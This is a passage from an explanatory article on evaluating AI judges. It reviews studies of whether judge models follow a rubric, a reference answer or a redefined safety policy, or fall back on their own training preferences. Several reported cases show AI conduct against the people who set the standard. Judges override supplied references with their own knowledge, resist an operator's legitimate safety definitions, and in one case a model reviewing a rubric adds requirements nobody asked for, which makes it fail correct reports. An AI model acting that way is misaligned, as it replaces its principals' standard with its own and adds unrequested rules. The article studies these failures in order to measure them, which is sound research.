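Murugadoss and colleagues also give two different figures for perplexity's lead on content criteria. Their introduction reports correlations of 0.51 for perplexity and 0.44 for prompting, a lead of 16%, but they later put the lead at "more than 20%". The difference may come from which prompts they averaged. In either case, the lead depends on two criteria, harmlessness and readability. Across the seven content criteria with separate figures, perplexity averages 0.55, against 0.43, 0.49 and 0.49 for the three prompts. Without those two criteria, perplexity averages 0.42 and the prompts 0.45, 0.47 and 0.43. Perplexity did very well on a few criteria that concern the surface of the text,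 but not on "textual quality" in general. On naturalness it reached 0.274, while every prompt reached at least 0.454.

### Why a flat curve is not disobedience

A judge whose scores hardly change when instructions are added is not necessarily ignoring them. An experienced editor marking articles for fluency would give much the same marks after reading a definition of fluency, because she already knows what it means. Murugadoss and colleagues offer a similar explanation for GPT-4 Turbo, whose prior knowledge of the criteria, they suggest, already agreed with the raters'. That knowledge comes from training, but using it to carry out an instruction is different from letting a preference override the instruction. The test cannot separate the two because it has no conflict items, in which the instructions contradict the model's prior judgments. Murugadoss and colleagues write in the conference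 version that such instructions could be a serious problem for judges, but they leave them to future work.

A judge may also be unable to apply the rubric. If it cannot tell a sound argument from a broken one, a better description of soundness will not improve its scores much. For logical correctness on Flask, GPT-4 Turbo's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with human scores, while Llama 3 70B's had a correlation of only 0.34. GPT-4 Turbo was the only judge that gave bad solutions low scores. The others mostly rated them very good.

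The perplexity results have a similar gap. Perplexity can match people's scores without having any effect on the judge's. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of $r_{JH}$ with the human ones, and perplexity (with its sign flipped) has a correlation of $r_{PH}$ with them. The correlation between the judge and perplexity can then be anything in the range

$$r_{JH}\,r_{PH} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{JH}^2)(1-r_{PH}^2)}$$

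For fluency, $r_{JH}$ was 0.312 with the full rubric and $r_{PH}$ was 0.430, so the correlation between the judges' scores and perplexity could be anywhere from −0.72 to 0.99. (Both figures are averages over several judges, so this range is only an illustration.) The judges could have followed perplexity almost exactly or mostly gone against it. Murugadoss and colleagues compared the judges' scores and perplexity with human ratings, but not with each other. Even a high correlation between the two would not show whether familiar wording causes high scores. Testing that requires holding quality fixed.

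Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, found a similar gap inside the models. They gave 25 small open models 75 answers from a Taiwanese English exam. For the longest essays, a simple statistical model could predict the human score from the judge's internal activations, explaining 77% of the variance on average at the best layer, so the activations contained information about quality. The team then took essays with, for example, deliberately damaged grammar and pushed the activations in the direction associated with good grammar. This moved the score only about 2% more than a push in the direction of another criterion, such as vocabulary. Even in the seven models that agreed best with people, the criteria could not be adjusted separately.

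These were base models, with no instruction tuning or preference training. A judge that gives similar scores whichever criterion the prompt names may therefore be scoring by a general impression of quality that it had before RLHF.

### Newer judges gain most from what they could not have known

All the judges in that study date from 2024 or earlier. They are several generations behind the models in use at the end of 2026, and none reasoned at length before answering. Later studies varied the amount of instruction given to newer judges, and some found much larger effects.

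Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed parts of the prompt from BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark with hand-written criteria for each task. The correlations with human scores were as follows.

| The prompt contains | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and a reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
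| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Without either, GPT-4o lost 0.179 and Llama lost 0.295. In the older study, GPT-4 Turbo gained only 0.055 from the generic prompt to the full rubric. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ, but a natural explanation is that a criterion written for one task can specify what a good answer contains, while a definition of fluency adds nothing the judge hasn't already seen thousands of times.

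When Yamauchi and colleagues described only the scores 1 and 5, the judges agreed with people about as well as when all five scores were described. Asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning made almost no difference with the full prompt (0.666 with reasoning, 0.664 without), but it helped when the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference answer (0.487 with reasoning, 0.422 without).

The clearest evidence for this explanation comes from exam grading. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, grade answers to questions from Taiwanese national exams. On 12 questions, Lin first removed the criteria and score levels from the prompt, then the official answer too. Lin measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between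 answers rather than between judges. It was 0.880 with everything in the prompt, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with none of these. In the last condition, scores also rose by 0.074 of full marks.

What happened on individual questions is more telling. Without the official answer, the judges still separated good answers from bad on a mathematics question and a civics question, where they could work out the answer themselves. On questions that they could only check against the key, the spread between answers shrank to about a third of what it had been. So these judges clearly depended on the prompt, but only where it held something they could not supply. (No human examiner marked the answers, so the figures show how consistent the judges were and not whether they were right.)

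In Lin's exams, by contrast, the judges scored essays from six models within 0.04 of each other whether they had a 26-level rubric, a shorter prompt or no guidance. The essays may really have been equally good, or the judges may be unable to tell them apart, in which case the rubric could not produce different scores.

### Essay rubrics: short ones do most of the work

*Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) had four judges score 12,100 essays by learners of English with no rubric, a 78-word rubric and the original 375-word rubric. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B all did better with a rubric than without. Replacing the short rubric with the long one raised kappa by less than 0.01 for Claude and Llama,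 and made no significant difference for GPT-4o mini.

The rubric strongly affected Gemini 1.5 Flash, but made it a worse judge. With each step of added detail, its scores rose and moved away from the experts' scores. Yoshida suggests that some models handle long prompts badly.

How a rubric is presented to the judge can matter more than how long it is. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on essays and on checklists of whether an answer followed instructions. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how often the judge and the human raters put pairs of texts in the same order. GPT-4o's tau was 0.167 with the whole checklist in one prompt and 0.464 when the same questions were asked one per prompt. With the whole checklist in one prompt, it leaned heavily towards answering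 "yes" to every question.

For essays, they also added context and three scored examples. On one essay task, these changes together raised GPT-4o's tau for word choice from 0.439 to 0.554. On another, the score for content barely changed, from 0.696 to 0.698, perhaps because there was little room to improve. Llama's score for word choice fell from 0.547 to 0.507 when it received the examples and context, so even a change that usually helps needs checking on the judge being used.

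A less reassuring result from the same study involves essays that humans had scored with two rubrics, one for an overall score and one for separate scores on individual criteria. The rubrics were not equivalent, since raters were told to disregard writing conventions in the overall score, for example, while the other rubric included them. On one task, the tau between scores from the two rubrics was 0.591 for humans and at least 0.750 for GPT-4o. Huynh and colleagues read this as a consistent understanding of essay quality, but a judge that relies on an overall impression and pays too little attention to what each rubric includes would produce the same result. The human scores came from different people, which lowers their agreement and makes it hard to say how much of the gap is due to the judge.

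### Scores can move while agreement stays flat

Agreement with people may stay the same even when a judge's verdicts change. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* is the broadest recent test, with ten reasoning models and three levels of prompt detail. When the models rated the sentiment of a sentence, added detail made no difference to their agreement with people, which was 0.963 to 0.964 on Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). For toxicity, agreement rose from 0.910 to 0.941. Most of that gain came from one rating scale, −3 to 3. With a short prompt, judges rated toxicity too high on that scale, probably because they took zero to mean "neutral". The longer prompt explained how to use the numbers, and may have taught the judges little about toxicity.

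The ten models also marked answers to 600 difficult questions as correct or incorrect, with the official answer in the prompt. More detailed prompts made the judges stricter but no more accurate. Accuracy stayed at about 96.5%, while the share of errors that came from accepting wrong answers fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. This is a small change in absolute terms, because a judge made only about 21 errors in 600 and so accepted roughly 11 wrong answers instead of 17. Accuracy stayed flat partly because the study treated the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as the truth for most questions.

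*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) provides stronger evidence that current judges respond to a rubric's wording. Its panel of five judges included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Han and Kim found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most and had a language model rewrite them, sometimes with examples. On SummEval, this raised agreement between the judges by 0.069. Rewriting the same number of other clauses produced almost no gain, even though more of those rewrites came with examples. The judges therefore converged because of the content of the rewritten clauses, not simply because the prompt was longer or more polished.

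Yet they did not agree more with the human experts. Kendall's tau changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, covering medical answers and conversations, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the thresholds that Han and Kim had set in advance. Anyone who checked only human agreement on SummEval would have concluded that the new wording had no effect. The rewrite may have narrowed the clauses to a reading that the experts did not share.

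### How to run the test today

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (*PReMISE*, 2026) treat a judge with two different rubrics as two different measuring instruments, and ask how much a rubric adds over the same judge without one. That is the right comparison here. The judge's version, the texts, the scale and the output format should stay fixed while each prompt adds one thing to the previous one: the criterion's name, its definition, the score descriptions, scored examples and finally a reference answer. Small differences between prompts are easy to miss. In the study by Murugadoss and colleagues, for example, the shorter prompts described 1 as bad and 5 as very good, but the full rubric dropped those labels.

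Another useful control is a prompt with the wrong rubric, such as one for relevance when the human scores are for fluency. If the judge agrees with the human scores equally well with either rubric, that agreement doesn't depend on the fluency rubric. The wrong rubric is about as long as the right one, so this control also shows whether length alone changes the scores.

Each prompt needs several runs. Yamauchi and colleagues found that the average of five sampled scores correlated at 0.666 with human scores, compared with 0.635 for a single score with randomness switched off. Repeating an unchanged prompt also shows how much the scores vary by chance. In Lin's study, repeat gradings of the same answer were identical 73% of the time, so a new rubric that changes a quarter of such a judge's scores may have had no effect.

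The tester should then record three things for each criterion: how well the scores agree with people's, the average score, and the share of texts whose score changed. Correlation alone would not show that a judge had started scoring every text a point lower. If the judge is an open model, the tester can also compute perplexity from the same weights and correlate it with the judge's scores at each level of instruction, preferably among texts that people rated equally. For a closed judge, perplexity has to come from another model, so it measures how predictable the text is to that model, not to the judge.

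Detecting small differences between prompts takes many texts. With 100 texts, a correlation of 0.47 has a 95% interval from about 0.30 to 0.61, far wider than most of the gains in the Microsoft study, whose tables give no intervals. Comparing two prompts on the same texts is more precise. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty in the difference is to draw texts at random with replacement, recompute the difference, and repeat this a few thousand times. Texts that answer the same question or summarize the same article should be drawn together, as Han and Kim did. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, as Han and Kim paid $236.69 for an evaluation with over 100,000 judge calls.

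### How to read the curve

The two measurements that matter most are agreement with people and the change in the scores themselves.

| Agreement with people as instructions grow | The judge's scores | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Barely change | The judge already applies the criterion as the raters did, it ignores the rubric, or it cannot detect the quality at all |
| Flat | Change clearly | The judge uses the rubric, but the rubric leaves out what the raters went by |
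| Rises | Change clearly | The prompt supplies something the judge lacked, and the judge uses it |
| Falls | Change clearly | The judge handles long prompts badly, or the raters departed from the written rubric |

If agreement stays flat as instructions are added, its level helps explain why. If agreement is already about as high as between two raters, the judge can probably apply the criterion without the added instructions. If it is low and the scores cluster on one number, the judge is more likely unable to apply the criterion. If it is low and the scores are spread out, the judge is grading some property of the text, and a high correlation between the scores and perplexity or length would be a clue to which one.

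A rising curve is good evidence that the prompt has some influence, but it does not show how much influence is left for training preferences or what the judge would do on conflict items. On TheNextChapter, the full rubric nearly doubled the correlation, but even then the judges' scores shared only about 12% of their variance with the raters'.

Results are hardest to interpret when agreement remains high and flat and the scores barely change. GPT-4 Turbo produced roughly this result once the prompt included the criterion's name. More detail about the same rubric requirements will not help in that case, so the tester has to change the requirements themselves.

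## Contradict the judge and see what it obeys

The most direct way to change the requirements is to reverse them. The tester runs the judge twice on the same two answers, first with a standard that favors answer A and then with one that favors answer B. A judge that follows the prompt will reverse its verdict, while one that follows a fixed preference will choose the same answer both times.

The tester doesn't need to know beforehand what the judge prefers. The judge compares the same two texts under two standards, one that favors A and one that favors B. If the judge's training favors either text, one of the standards will contradict that preference and make the pair a conflict item. Each standard can be a criterion, a set of weights or a reference answer, provided that it settles which text should win.

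The important measure is how often the judge is right under both standards. Counting changed verdicts is not enough, because a judge that picks at random also changes its verdict half the time. These are the expected results for four imaginary judges on 100 pairs, assuming that a judge's errors on the two verdicts are independent.

| Judge | Right both times | Same verdict both times | Wrong both times |
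|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the standard and follows a fixed preference | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Follows the standard but errs on one verdict in five | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| Follows the standard but errs on two verdicts in five | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| Picks at random | 25 | 50 | 25 |

The judge that gets two in five verdicts wrong gives the same verdict 48 times, even though it prefers neither text. So a low rate of correct reversals can come from either a preference or inaccuracy. The last column helps distinguish the two, because a fixed preference never makes a judge wrong both times.

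### Reversed health rubrics

HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, each with criteria written by clinicians. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 of the conversations, with answers from two small models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A third, Mistral-7B, rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then decided whether each answer met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one. Its verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

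That looks like a judge that ignores its rubric, but the full counts suggest something else.

| Verdicts under the two criteria | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed one, failed the other | 168 | 322 |
| Failed both | 824 | 646 |
| Passed both | 8 | 31 |

If each reversed criterion were the exact negation of the original, every answer would meet exactly one of the two, so half of all verdicts would be passes. But only 9% of the judge's verdicts on Gemma's answers and 19% on Llama's were passes. When the judge passed an answer under one criterion, it failed the same answer under the other more than 90% of the time. So it tended to fail answers under either criterion, rather than passing the same favored answers under both.

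One possible reason is that many of the reversed criteria were opposites rather than negations. Suppose the original criterion requires an answer to recommend a flu vaccine and the reversed one requires it to advise against the vaccine. An answer that never mentions vaccines meets neither criterion, so a judge should fail it on both. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the meaning was reversed, but pairs like this could pass such a check.

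A second experiment kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer. For each criterion, Mistral-7B wrote one answer to meet it and another to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs. The judge got both right in 37.7% of pairs, gave the same verdict to both in 44.4%, and got both wrong in 17.8%. (Bagaria and colleagues put the share of unchanged verdicts at 39.6%, but their own counts add up to 44.4%.) These results are close to those of the imaginary judge that errs on two verdicts in five. The judge also passed about half of these answers, so it wasn't simply harsh. Either the judge was bad at telling whether an answer met a criterion, or Mistral-7B was bad at writing answers that did.

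In either case, the reversed rubrics are weak evidence that training overrides the prompt. A judge that often cannot detect whether an answer meets a criterion will not respond reliably when the criterion changes, whatever its preferences. The judge was also a 7-billion-parameter model, far below the models most people would choose for medical grading at the end of 2026.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion, without the answer. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, where chance is 0.5. The classifier may have done well because certain wording pushes the judge towards certain verdicts, or only because it recognized demanding criteria, which answers are less likely to meet.

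### Families of matched criteria

Uyar, an independent researcher, built a more tightly controlled test in *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*. Uyar gave judges pairs of two-sentence biographies of the same person. Both were true and gave the same occupation, but they differed in one other fact. For instance, one biography gave Loretta Graziano Breuning's field as happiness and the other as management. The rubric gave more weight to one of the two facts, and that alone determined which biography should win.

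Each pair came with four versions of the rubric, which Uyar calls a criterion family: a base version, two paraphrases that keep the same winner, and a reversal that gives more weight to the other fact. The judge saw every version with the biographies in both orders. For each version, Uyar then combined the two orders into one score per biography:

$$S(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln p(c \mid c \text{ shown first}) + \ln p(c \mid c \text{ shown second})\right]$$

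where $p$ is the probability that the judge gave to the label of biography $c$. The biography with the higher score wins. A family counts as correct only if all four verdicts are right, so a judge that always prefers the same biography scores zero, and one that guesses scores about 6%.

On 600 families, the results were as follows.

| | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the base rubric | 0.783 | 0.727 |
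| Right on the whole family | 0.498 | 0.217 |
| Right on the reversal, where the base verdict was right | 0.740 | 0.429 |
| Right on both paraphrases, where the base verdict was right | 0.896 | 0.775 |
| Verdict depends on the order of the biographies | 0.292 | 0.944 |

The fall from 0.783 to 0.498 overstates Qwen's problem, because getting four verdicts right is harder than getting one. If Qwen had been right 78.3% of the time on each version independently, it would have got all four right in only 38% of families. When its base verdict was right, it was also right on 74% of the reversals, only a little below its base accuracy. The comparable figure for Llama was 43%, which is worse than guessing.

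Llama, however, chose whichever biography came first 92% of the time, so its failures don't look like a preference for one kind of biography. It could still reach 0.727 on the base rubric because Uyar's score combines the two orders. Suppose a judge gives the first biography a probability of 0.9 when it is the right one and 0.8 when it is the wrong one. It picks the first biography both times, but the right biography's probabilities (0.9 and 0.2) multiply to 0.18 and the wrong one's (0.1 and 0.8) to 0.08, so the combined verdict is right. Running this judge in only one order would mostly measure the effect of the order.

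Uyar examined 50 failures from each model. Order effects accounted for 34 of Qwen's and 36 of Llama's, while clear failures to follow the rubric accounted for 15 and 3. Most of Llama's other failures were ties. Failures that involved both order and disobedience counted only as order effects. Even in the 184 families where Qwen's verdicts never depended on order, its family accuracy was 0.217 below its base accuracy, compared with 0.285 over all 600 families.

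Uyar ran the same test on factual questions with an official answer key, where the reversal replaced the key with a wrong answer. Both models were right on at least 97% of these families. In one of the few failures, Qwen chose the dobra, the real currency of São Tomé and Príncipe, under all four versions and in both orders, although one version gave the Eastern Caribbean dollar as the official answer.

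### Swapped reference answers

A larger study found many more failures of this kind. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four datasets and replaced the reference answer with a wrong one. For the question "Who is Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*?", the original reference is Shere Khan and the replacement is Bing Russell, an American actor. The judge grades one answer at a time, which gives four combinations of reference and answer.

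| Reference in the prompt | Answer to grade | Right verdict | Verdict from knowledge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | Correct |

The measure is the judge's accuracy with the original references minus its accuracy with the swapped ones:

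$$\text{gap} = \text{ACC}_{\text{original}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{swapped}}$$

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of 0. A judge that ignores the reference and knows all the answers has a gap of 100 points, because it is right on the first two rows and wrong on the last two.

The swaps came in two main types. A random swap replaced the answer with another of the same type from the same dataset, such as a different person's name. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as "glaciers" for "volcanoes" in a question about what Iceland consists of. Lee and colleagues kept only swaps that contradicted the judges' knowledge, and people checked the items.

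The gaps were largest on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table below gives results for random swaps. Its last two columns show what the judges did with the swapped reference in the prompt. A judge that follows the reference would score 100% in the first of these columns and 0% in the second.

| Judge | Gap (points) | Accepted the answer that matched the reference | Accepted the true answer, which contradicted the reference |
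|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 30% | 58% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 | 15% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 40.0 | 93% | 76% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 94% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 99% | 8% |

Judges with similar gaps can behave very differently. GPT-4o seems to have accepted an answer only if it was true and also matched the reference, which no answer could do when the reference was false. It therefore rejected most of the true answers too, so it was not simply replacing the reference with its own knowledge. The small Qwen reasoning model made the opposite mistake and mostly accepted answers that met either condition. Llama came closest to grading from its own knowledge, because it accepted true answers that contradicted the reference about twice as often as false ones that matched it. The gap shows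 that a judge's knowledge interferes with its grading, but the two kinds of error need to be counted separately.

Plausible swaps produced smaller gaps. On SciQ, the gap fell to 22.0 points for GPT-4o and 13.2 for Llama 3.3 70B. Most judges also had smaller gaps on the other datasets than on SciQ. Larger models were not reliably better, and some did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

### Why the failures point to training

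These results might arise because a strange reference confuses a judge, even one with no competing belief. To test this, Lee and colleagues had each judge answer the questions and selected those where its answer differed from the original reference. They then used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. For example, GPT-4o gave "secularism" as the word for the separation of church and state, while the dataset had "separationism".

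With these swaps, the gap nearly vanished. The judges were still comparing answers with replaced references, so neither the grading format nor the replacement itself can explain the earlier failures. Unlike the earlier replacements, the new references agreed with what the judges had learned in training.

On these items, however, judges did about equally well with both references, even though the original was the one that contradicted the judge's answer. If judges always followed their own answers over the reference, they would have done worse with the original, and the gap would have been negative. The most likely reason they didn't is that a judge that answers a question wrongly is often unsure of the answer, and may recognize the right one when the prompt supplies it.

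Other results suggest that the strength of the belief matters. Lee and colleagues replaced people's names with those of very famous or obscure people, judged by Wikipedia page views, and the famous names produced larger gaps. A model has probably learned enough about Dwayne Johnson to reject him as the star of *The Elephant Man*, but may have learned almost nothing about an obscure person. The gap was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. This is fairly reassuring, because people who rely on a reference answer to correct an out-of-date judge will usually be asking about facts that change.

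These results concern the judges' knowledge rather than their taste. The judges rejected "Bing Russell" because it was false, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they disliked how the answer read. The experiment also doesn't show which stage of training was responsible. A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, so a judge could fail this test without any preference training.

### Stricter prompts and reasoning

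When Uyar told the judges more firmly to follow the standard, Qwen's family accuracy on the biographies rose from 0.498 to 0.670, but Llama's fell from 0.217 to 0.132. Llama's base accuracy also fell, from 0.727 to 0.577, and it now chose the first biography 99.4% of the time. The stricter wording evidently did not fix Llama's real problem, which was that it chose by the order of the biographies.

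Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on GPT-4o. These are the gaps in points, so lower is better.

| Prompt | SciQ, random swaps | SciQ, plausible swaps | PopQA, random swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 |
| Told to go by the reference alone | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| Given examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 |
| Asked to reason before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 |
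| Majority verdict over several reasoned attempts | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 |

The standard prompt may not make clear what to do when the reference is plainly false, so telling GPT-4o to go by the reference alone is an especially informative change. It lowered the gap on SciQ by about 15 points, to 34. The choice of template had a larger effect, since GPT-4o's gap on the same items was 74.3 points with a grading prompt from an earlier study.

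Asking the judge to reason helped when the false reference answer was plausible, and it also helped on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about people. It made things worse when the reference answer to a science question was absurd. In the Jungle Book item, GPT-4o noted that the reference was incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the right answer, and marked the answer that matched the reference as wrong. Lee and colleagues read 50 such chains of reasoning and found the same pattern in all of them. But they had chosen only cases in which reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one, so the 50 cases show how this failure happens but not how common it is.

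Models trained to reason did better. On SciQ with random swaps, the gap was 49.3 points for the ordinary Qwen-3-30B, 13.8 for its reasoning version, and only 2.3 for GPT-5, which also reasons. But for Qwen-3-4B, reasoning narrowed the gap only from 44.3 to 40.0. Reasoning therefore probably helps a capable model keep track of which standard applies, as it did when Pan and colleagues forbade judges to pick a winner. It doesn't guarantee this, because a judge can also use its reasoning to argue against the reference.

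### Setting a rubric against a taste

A test of training preferences needs a standard that opposes the judge's preferences, not its knowledge. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, did something close to this with real chatbot conversations. They used votes from LMArena, a site where people compare two chatbot answers, and selected creative and everyday requests that didn't depend on technical accuracy. GPT-4o read each pair of answers and wrote some criteria that favored one answer and some that favored the other. Each pair could then be used to test a judge with criteria that agreed with the person's vote and with criteria that opposed it.

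These are the percentages of right verdicts on topics that Jia and colleagues set aside for testing.

| Judge | Criteria agree with the vote | Criteria oppose the vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, given no criteria | 59.5 | 40.5 |

The criteria had a large effect. Without them, Qwen3-4B chose in 40.5% of cases the answer that people had rejected, and with opposing criteria it did so in 78.6%. But every judge did 5 to 12 points worse when the criteria opposed the vote. Jia and colleagues conclude that preference training biased the models towards what the crowd prefers.

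This table probably overstates how well the judges follow criteria that oppose their own preferences, because the crowd's preferences only roughly match the judges' own. Without criteria, Qwen3-4B already preferred the rejected answer in 40.5% of pairs, so the opposing criteria did not conflict with its preference on those pairs. If it got all of those right, it followed the criteria on 38.1 of the remaining 59.5 percentage points, or 64%. This is the lowest rate these figures allow, and the true rate would be higher if it got some of the easy pairs wrong.

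The gap between the columns might also arise because people may have rejected answers that were worse, and it is harder to write a convincing criterion that favors a worse answer. Fine-tuning offers some evidence against this. After Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on such criteria, it scored 97.0% when the criteria agreed with the vote and 97.5% when the criteria opposed it. The opposing criteria were therefore not harder to apply, unless the model had learned to recognize something about how GPT-4o worded them.

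With this fine-tuned judge, a request for detailed answers and a request for concise ones produced nearly opposite rankings of 12 chatbots (a Kendall correlation of −0.83). Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from last place to first. A user with unusual requirements would want a judge to adapt like this, but the result doesn't show that an ordinary prompted judge would.

### Safety rules that contradict safety training

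Alloula and colleagues' rewritten definitions of "safe" also oppose something developers deliberately train into models. Under one version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information on a sensitive topic was unsafe, so a judge had to fail a request for self-harm support services. The judges changed far fewer verdicts than these definitions required.

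As a control, the study also tested a rule under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most judges applied it almost perfectly to texts about sports and other harmless subjects, so they could follow an odd definition when their training gave them no reason to resist it. Most also followed it when the texts were requests about harmful subjects, which the rule counted as safe. But the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got 15% to 45% of these requests wrong.

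Alloula and colleagues then replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "Category 1" and "Category 2" without otherwise changing what the definitions meant. Judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new definitions, which suggests that the word "safe" evokes a standard from training. But the additional changes did not always make the verdicts more accurate. On the multilingual requests, balanced accuracy rose from 57.5% to 68.1% under the self-harm and sexual-content definition, but only from 54.1% to 55.9% under the stricter one. When judges graded chatbot replies to those requests under the stricter definition, it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%.

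Of the judges in the study, GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most responsive to new definitions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was consistently among the least. Some of this resistance may be intentional, because a model that called harmful requests safe whenever a prompt told it to would be easy to misuse. But the resistance still causes grading errors for someone applying a legitimate policy of their own.

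### What the newest judges do

Evidence from late 2026 shows that rubrics can strongly control frontier judges' verdicts when nothing opposes the rubrics. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on reports about security flaws in simulated cloud systems. Without a rubric, every judge passed every correct report. With six hand-written checks, the judges passed 96% to 100% of the same reports. With twelve checks written by Opus, they passed 0% to 4%, mostly because those checks required things that the task had not, such as advice on how to fix the flaw.

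So a rubric reversed the judges' verdicts on nearly all the correct reports, with little difference among the three models. But the checks covered concrete facts, such as whether a report recommended disabling anonymous access, and preference training gives a model little reason to see a recommendation that isn't there. The reversals also went only from pass to fail, and no rubric required the judges to pass a report they would have preferred to fail.

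Length is the natural candidate for a known preference to test, and *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, provides recent evidence that judges still favor longer answers. They chose the longer of two answers in 64.9% of comparisons, while people did so in 60.2%. For overall quality, the difference between judges and people was negligible when the answers were within 25% of each other in length, but it reached 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long. The preference is thus fairly mild on average, and a test that uses answers of similar length would miss it.

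Length is also easy to confuse with quality. Lin found that longer exam answers to the same question got higher scores from all six judges, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But the two families of models had almost equal average scores (0.868 and 0.875), even though one wrote answers more than twice as long as the other's. Longer answers to a given question tended to cover more of the rubric, and the judges apparently gave higher scores for that coverage.

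*Judging the Judges*, a 2026 study of ways to reduce judges' biases (not the 2024 paper of the same title), offers a way to separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. It used 50 pairs in which one answer was a longer version of the other with no new facts, and 25 pairs in which one answer was a complete text and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that responds only to length would prefer the longer answer in both sets, while one that responds only to quality would prefer the complete text but not the padded answer. Three of the judges preferred both the padded answers and the complete ones, so length and quality both had some effect on their choices.

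None of these studies combined such pairs with opposite rubrics, which would be the most direct test of a preference for length. A tester could show the judge the padded pairs under two prompts, one saying that the shorter answer wins if the facts are the same and the other saying that the longer one wins. To test tone the same way, the tester could write a blunt and a warm version of one reply, with identical advice, and tell the judge to pick the blunter version in one prompt and the warmer one in the other. If the judge is right 98% of the time when told to pick the warmer version and 80% of the time when told to pick the blunter one, its preference for warmth is affecting its verdicts.

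### How to build good conflict items

Before writing any rubrics, the tester should find out what the judge prefers by showing it each pair without criteria, several times and in both orders. The tester then keeps the pairs in which the judge consistently chooses the same answer and writes two rubrics for each, one that agrees with the judge's choice and one that opposes it. Inaccuracy lowers the judge's score under both rubrics, while a preference raises one score and lowers the other, so the difference between the scores measures the preference better than the flip rate alone.

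The reversal has to be exact. For a pass-or-fail criterion, the tester should use the negation ("does not recommend a vaccine") rather than the opposite ("advises against a vaccine"), and check that every answer meets exactly one of the two criteria. For comparisons, swapping the weights of two criteria works well. The criteria should be ones that any reader can verify. In 2,707 comparisons, disagreement about the winner rose from 0.6% to 28.8% when Pan and colleagues derived the winner from other raters' criterion scores instead of the rater's own. With criteria that subjective, a judge could follow the rubric and still appear to disobey it.

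Some items should test whether the judge can do the task at all. If it cannot identify the blunter of two answers when asked only that, its failure to prefer the blunter one is little evidence that its training preferences overrode the prompt. An arbitrary rule like the one about ball sports tests whether the judge can follow an unfamiliar standard, and a paraphrase of each rubric tests whether it responds to wording rather than meaning.

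The prompt should also specify which source the judge should follow when sources conflict. If the reference answer is deliberately false, the prompt should tell the judge to grade by it even if it seems wrong. Otherwise, a judge that rejects a false answer may have made a reasonable guess about what the user wanted.

Experimenters should not ask a model to improve the finished rubrics. When Asgari and colleagues had Claude review a set of hand-written checks, it added its own requirements, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Such a review could easily bring the judge's own preferences into a rubric meant to oppose them.

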